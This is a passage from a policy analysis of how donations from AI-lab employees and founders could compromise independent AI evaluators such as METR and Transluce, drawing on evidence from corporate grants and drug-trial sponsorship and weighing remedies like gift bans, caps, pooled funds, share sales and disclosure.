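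If the nonprofit still has the shares and pays for Coefficient Giving's grants, a fall in Anthropic's value could eventually reduce funding for the groups Coefficient supports. If it has sold them, only the personal ties remain. In either case, one critical report would barely move the share price, for the reason given earlier about small grants. A recipient therefore has more cause to worry about upsetting people than about shrinking the endowment.

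Bass calls METR part of Good Ventures' network, but METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient in its account of its funding. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, though it adds that there are "many others". One named donor, Geoff Ralston, signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

METR has some indirect exposure to Anthropic's success. It has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn. It also takes grants from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on AI safety. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund without choosing any recipient, and METR's ban on gifts "at the direction of" employees might not cover that donation.

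Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such intermediaries change very little. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he asks how the public would react if BP and Shell's investors funded a charity that funded the groups inspecting oil companies. METR's own conflict policy includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, an evaluator can lose credibility even if the money has never changed its reports. Politicians and commentators hostile to effective altruism have already attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement, as Curi (2026) described in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

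His analogy is less convincing when the donor wants the inspectors to be tough. Many of the people funding AI evaluators have said that AI might kill everyone, which oil investors have rarely said about their industry. But the public cannot easily verify a donor's motives and has to decide whether to believe the evaluator without knowing them.

### What happened in other industries

Companies have funded nonprofits and scientists for decades, so researchers have measured how recipients tend to act afterward. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched grants from corporate foundations with comments that companies and nonprofits sent to US federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, that nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same proposed rules as the company. Its comments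 were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

They also found that when a company's recent grantees had commented on the same rule as the company, the regulator's discussion of the final version was more similar to the company's comments. Such grants are legal but hard to trace, so regulators may have taken the nonprofits' views as independent support.

Companies might give to groups that were about to agree with them anyway. The timing makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but a company could still fund a nonprofit because it noticed the group becoming interested in a rule. For a regulator, it hardly matters whether the money led to the agreement or the company saw the agreement coming, since the nonprofit's support is less independent than it looks in either case.

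Medicine provides evidence about researchers who test a sponsor's product. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

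The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, and did somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Manufacturers may have sponsored studies of products they already expected to succeed, or picked weaker treatments for comparison. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results. An AI evaluator under similar pressure could report every number honestly and still choose easier tests or write a more favorable summary than the results justify.

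Both bodies of evidence concern money from companies, which differs from employees' personal gifts. A company makes one decision about a grant, with its commercial interests in mind. If 100 employees each give $50,000 to a group, no single donor can take away more than 1% of the total. Employees also disagree among themselves, as the political donations of OpenAI's staff showed, and some may give because they want their employer criticized.

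That protection weakens if the employees react together. They read the same internal messages, and a report that angers the whole company could cost the group much of its $5 million at once. Someone giving from a donor-advised fund also loses nothing by punishing a critic and sending the next grant somewhere else, because the money has to go to charity anyway.

The founders' gifts will be closer to corporate money. A founder who gives $100 million makes one decision, helps run the company that the recipient might criticize, and can't easily be replaced by other donors. The studies of corporate gifts are therefore a better guide to what may happen if the founders fund evaluators than to the effect of an engineer's $10,000 gift. They are still only a rough guide, because drug companies sponsor trials largely to sell drugs, while the founders have said they want to prevent a catastrophe.

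### Refusing gifts or limiting them

Refusing money from lab employees is the most reliable way to keep it from influencing an evaluator, and outsiders can easily understand the rule. METR's *Why donate?* states the ban next to the instructions for donors, so every donor has a chance to see it before giving.

The rule costs METR a lot of potential income, including the donation match on any Anthropic shares it turns down. In the earlier appeal for donations, METR explained that its growth depended on recruiting researchers, and that this depended partly on fundraising because AI companies paid so well. Refusing lab money makes it harder for METR to compete with the labs for staff. METR is well known and has found other large donors, but a new evaluator with three employees might not survive under the same rule.

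Recipients could instead limit how much of their funding comes from any one source. METR's old limit of 50% on funding from lab employees was too high to offer much protection, because few organizations could lose half their income without major layoffs. A lower limit would be expensive for a group such as Transluce, which got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees. To reduce that share to 10% without raising more from other sources, Transluce would have had to decline about three-quarters of the Anthropic employees' money, losing nearly a quarter of its revenue. To keep all of their money under the same limit, it would have needed more than four times as much from other donors.

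The definition of a source would matter as much as the percentage. If the limit applied to each person, 40 Anthropic employees could each give 2% and together provide 80% of the budget. The limit would have to apply to the combined donations of a company's staff, and preferably include former staff who still hold its shares. Even under a sensible limit, an evaluator can be reluctant to offend the labs as a group, because its whole budget could still come from the staff of ten labs, at 10% per lab.

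### Pooled funds that hide the donor

A pooled fund could collect money from many lab employees and make grants without telling recipients whose money they received. Recipients then could not flatter particular donors, and a donor who disliked a report could not cut off its author. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

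For this to work, donors have to give up control before the manager chooses the grants. If they can leave each year, the manager has to keep them happy, and recipients will learn what the manager likes. Recipients may also know roughly who is in the pool. Suppose Anthropic staff provide 60% of a fund and everyone knows it. A grantee that angers them might fear that the fund will shrink, and other grantees might pressure that grantee to keep quiet.

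Like other kinds of delegation, a pooled fund makes less use of lab donors' inside knowledge. Donors could still advise the manager, if the manager published their advice or at least barred donors from judging groups that assess their employer. The secrecy that protects recipients can also mislead the public, who may not realize that most of a neutral-sounding fund's money came from one lab's staff. The fund could solve this by publishing the percentage that came from each company's staff, without naming anyone.

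Government money avoids more of these problems. METR already gets support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own reasons to want certain results, and an administration that wants its country's AI companies to win could stop funding an evaluator that finds fault with them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes assessors' funding as brittle because many assessors are small and rely heavily on the companies they assess. An evaluator with several government and private funders would be better protected than one that relied on a single government.

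### Selling the shares first

If an evaluator keeps Anthropic shares that a donor gave it, its savings depend on the company it tests. An evaluator with $10 million in such shares would lose $500,000 if its report caused a 5% fall in the price. Requiring the donor or the donor-advised fund to sell the shares and give cash instead removes that conflict. Transluce, as an organization, already refuses to hold shares in AI developers, and it keeps staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's models.

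Selling the shares does much less about the conflict created by future gifts, because the donors may still have most of their wealth in Anthropic and the recipient still knows where next year's money would come from. A charity that sells also gives up any later rise in the shares, which is the benefit Tallinn sees in keeping such exposure. For an evaluator, that loss is worth accepting. A malaria charity has less reason to worry about the conflict because it has nothing to say about Anthropic, though it might sell anyway so that its budget doesn't depend on one company.

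The lock-up also prevents most employees from selling their shares immediately. Until employees can sell or donate them, potential recipients can only hope for the money. They may be most tempted to keep quiet during this period, because a group that has received nothing yet doesn't know which donors it can offend without putting its funding at risk.

### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers allow for a funder's influence, though it doesn't remove that influence. A journalist who reads a Transluce report on Claude can look up the 32% and ask another evaluator for a second opinion. Transluce promises to disclose with each evaluation whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. It also counts bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation as AI developers, so it would treat a grant from the foundation as money from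 a developer.

Such rules should also cover ties to competitors, because a harsh report on one lab can help another. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of the outside assessors it would embed. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Two American cardiology bodies are stricter with the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

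Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To close that gap, evaluators would have to ask large donors what they own, and some donors would refuse to answer or give elsewhere. An evaluator could limit this problem by asking only those who provide more than, say, 5% of its budget, which would cover a founder or a large foundation but exempt an engineer who gives $1,000.

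Publishing donors' names has another drawback that publishing percentages avoids. An Anthropic employee may be willing to fund a test that embarrasses the company only if her colleagues don't find out. If the evaluator had to name her, it might lose her gift and keep those of colleagues who expect gentler reports. Its donors would then be less independent-minded as a group, even though its funding was more transparent.
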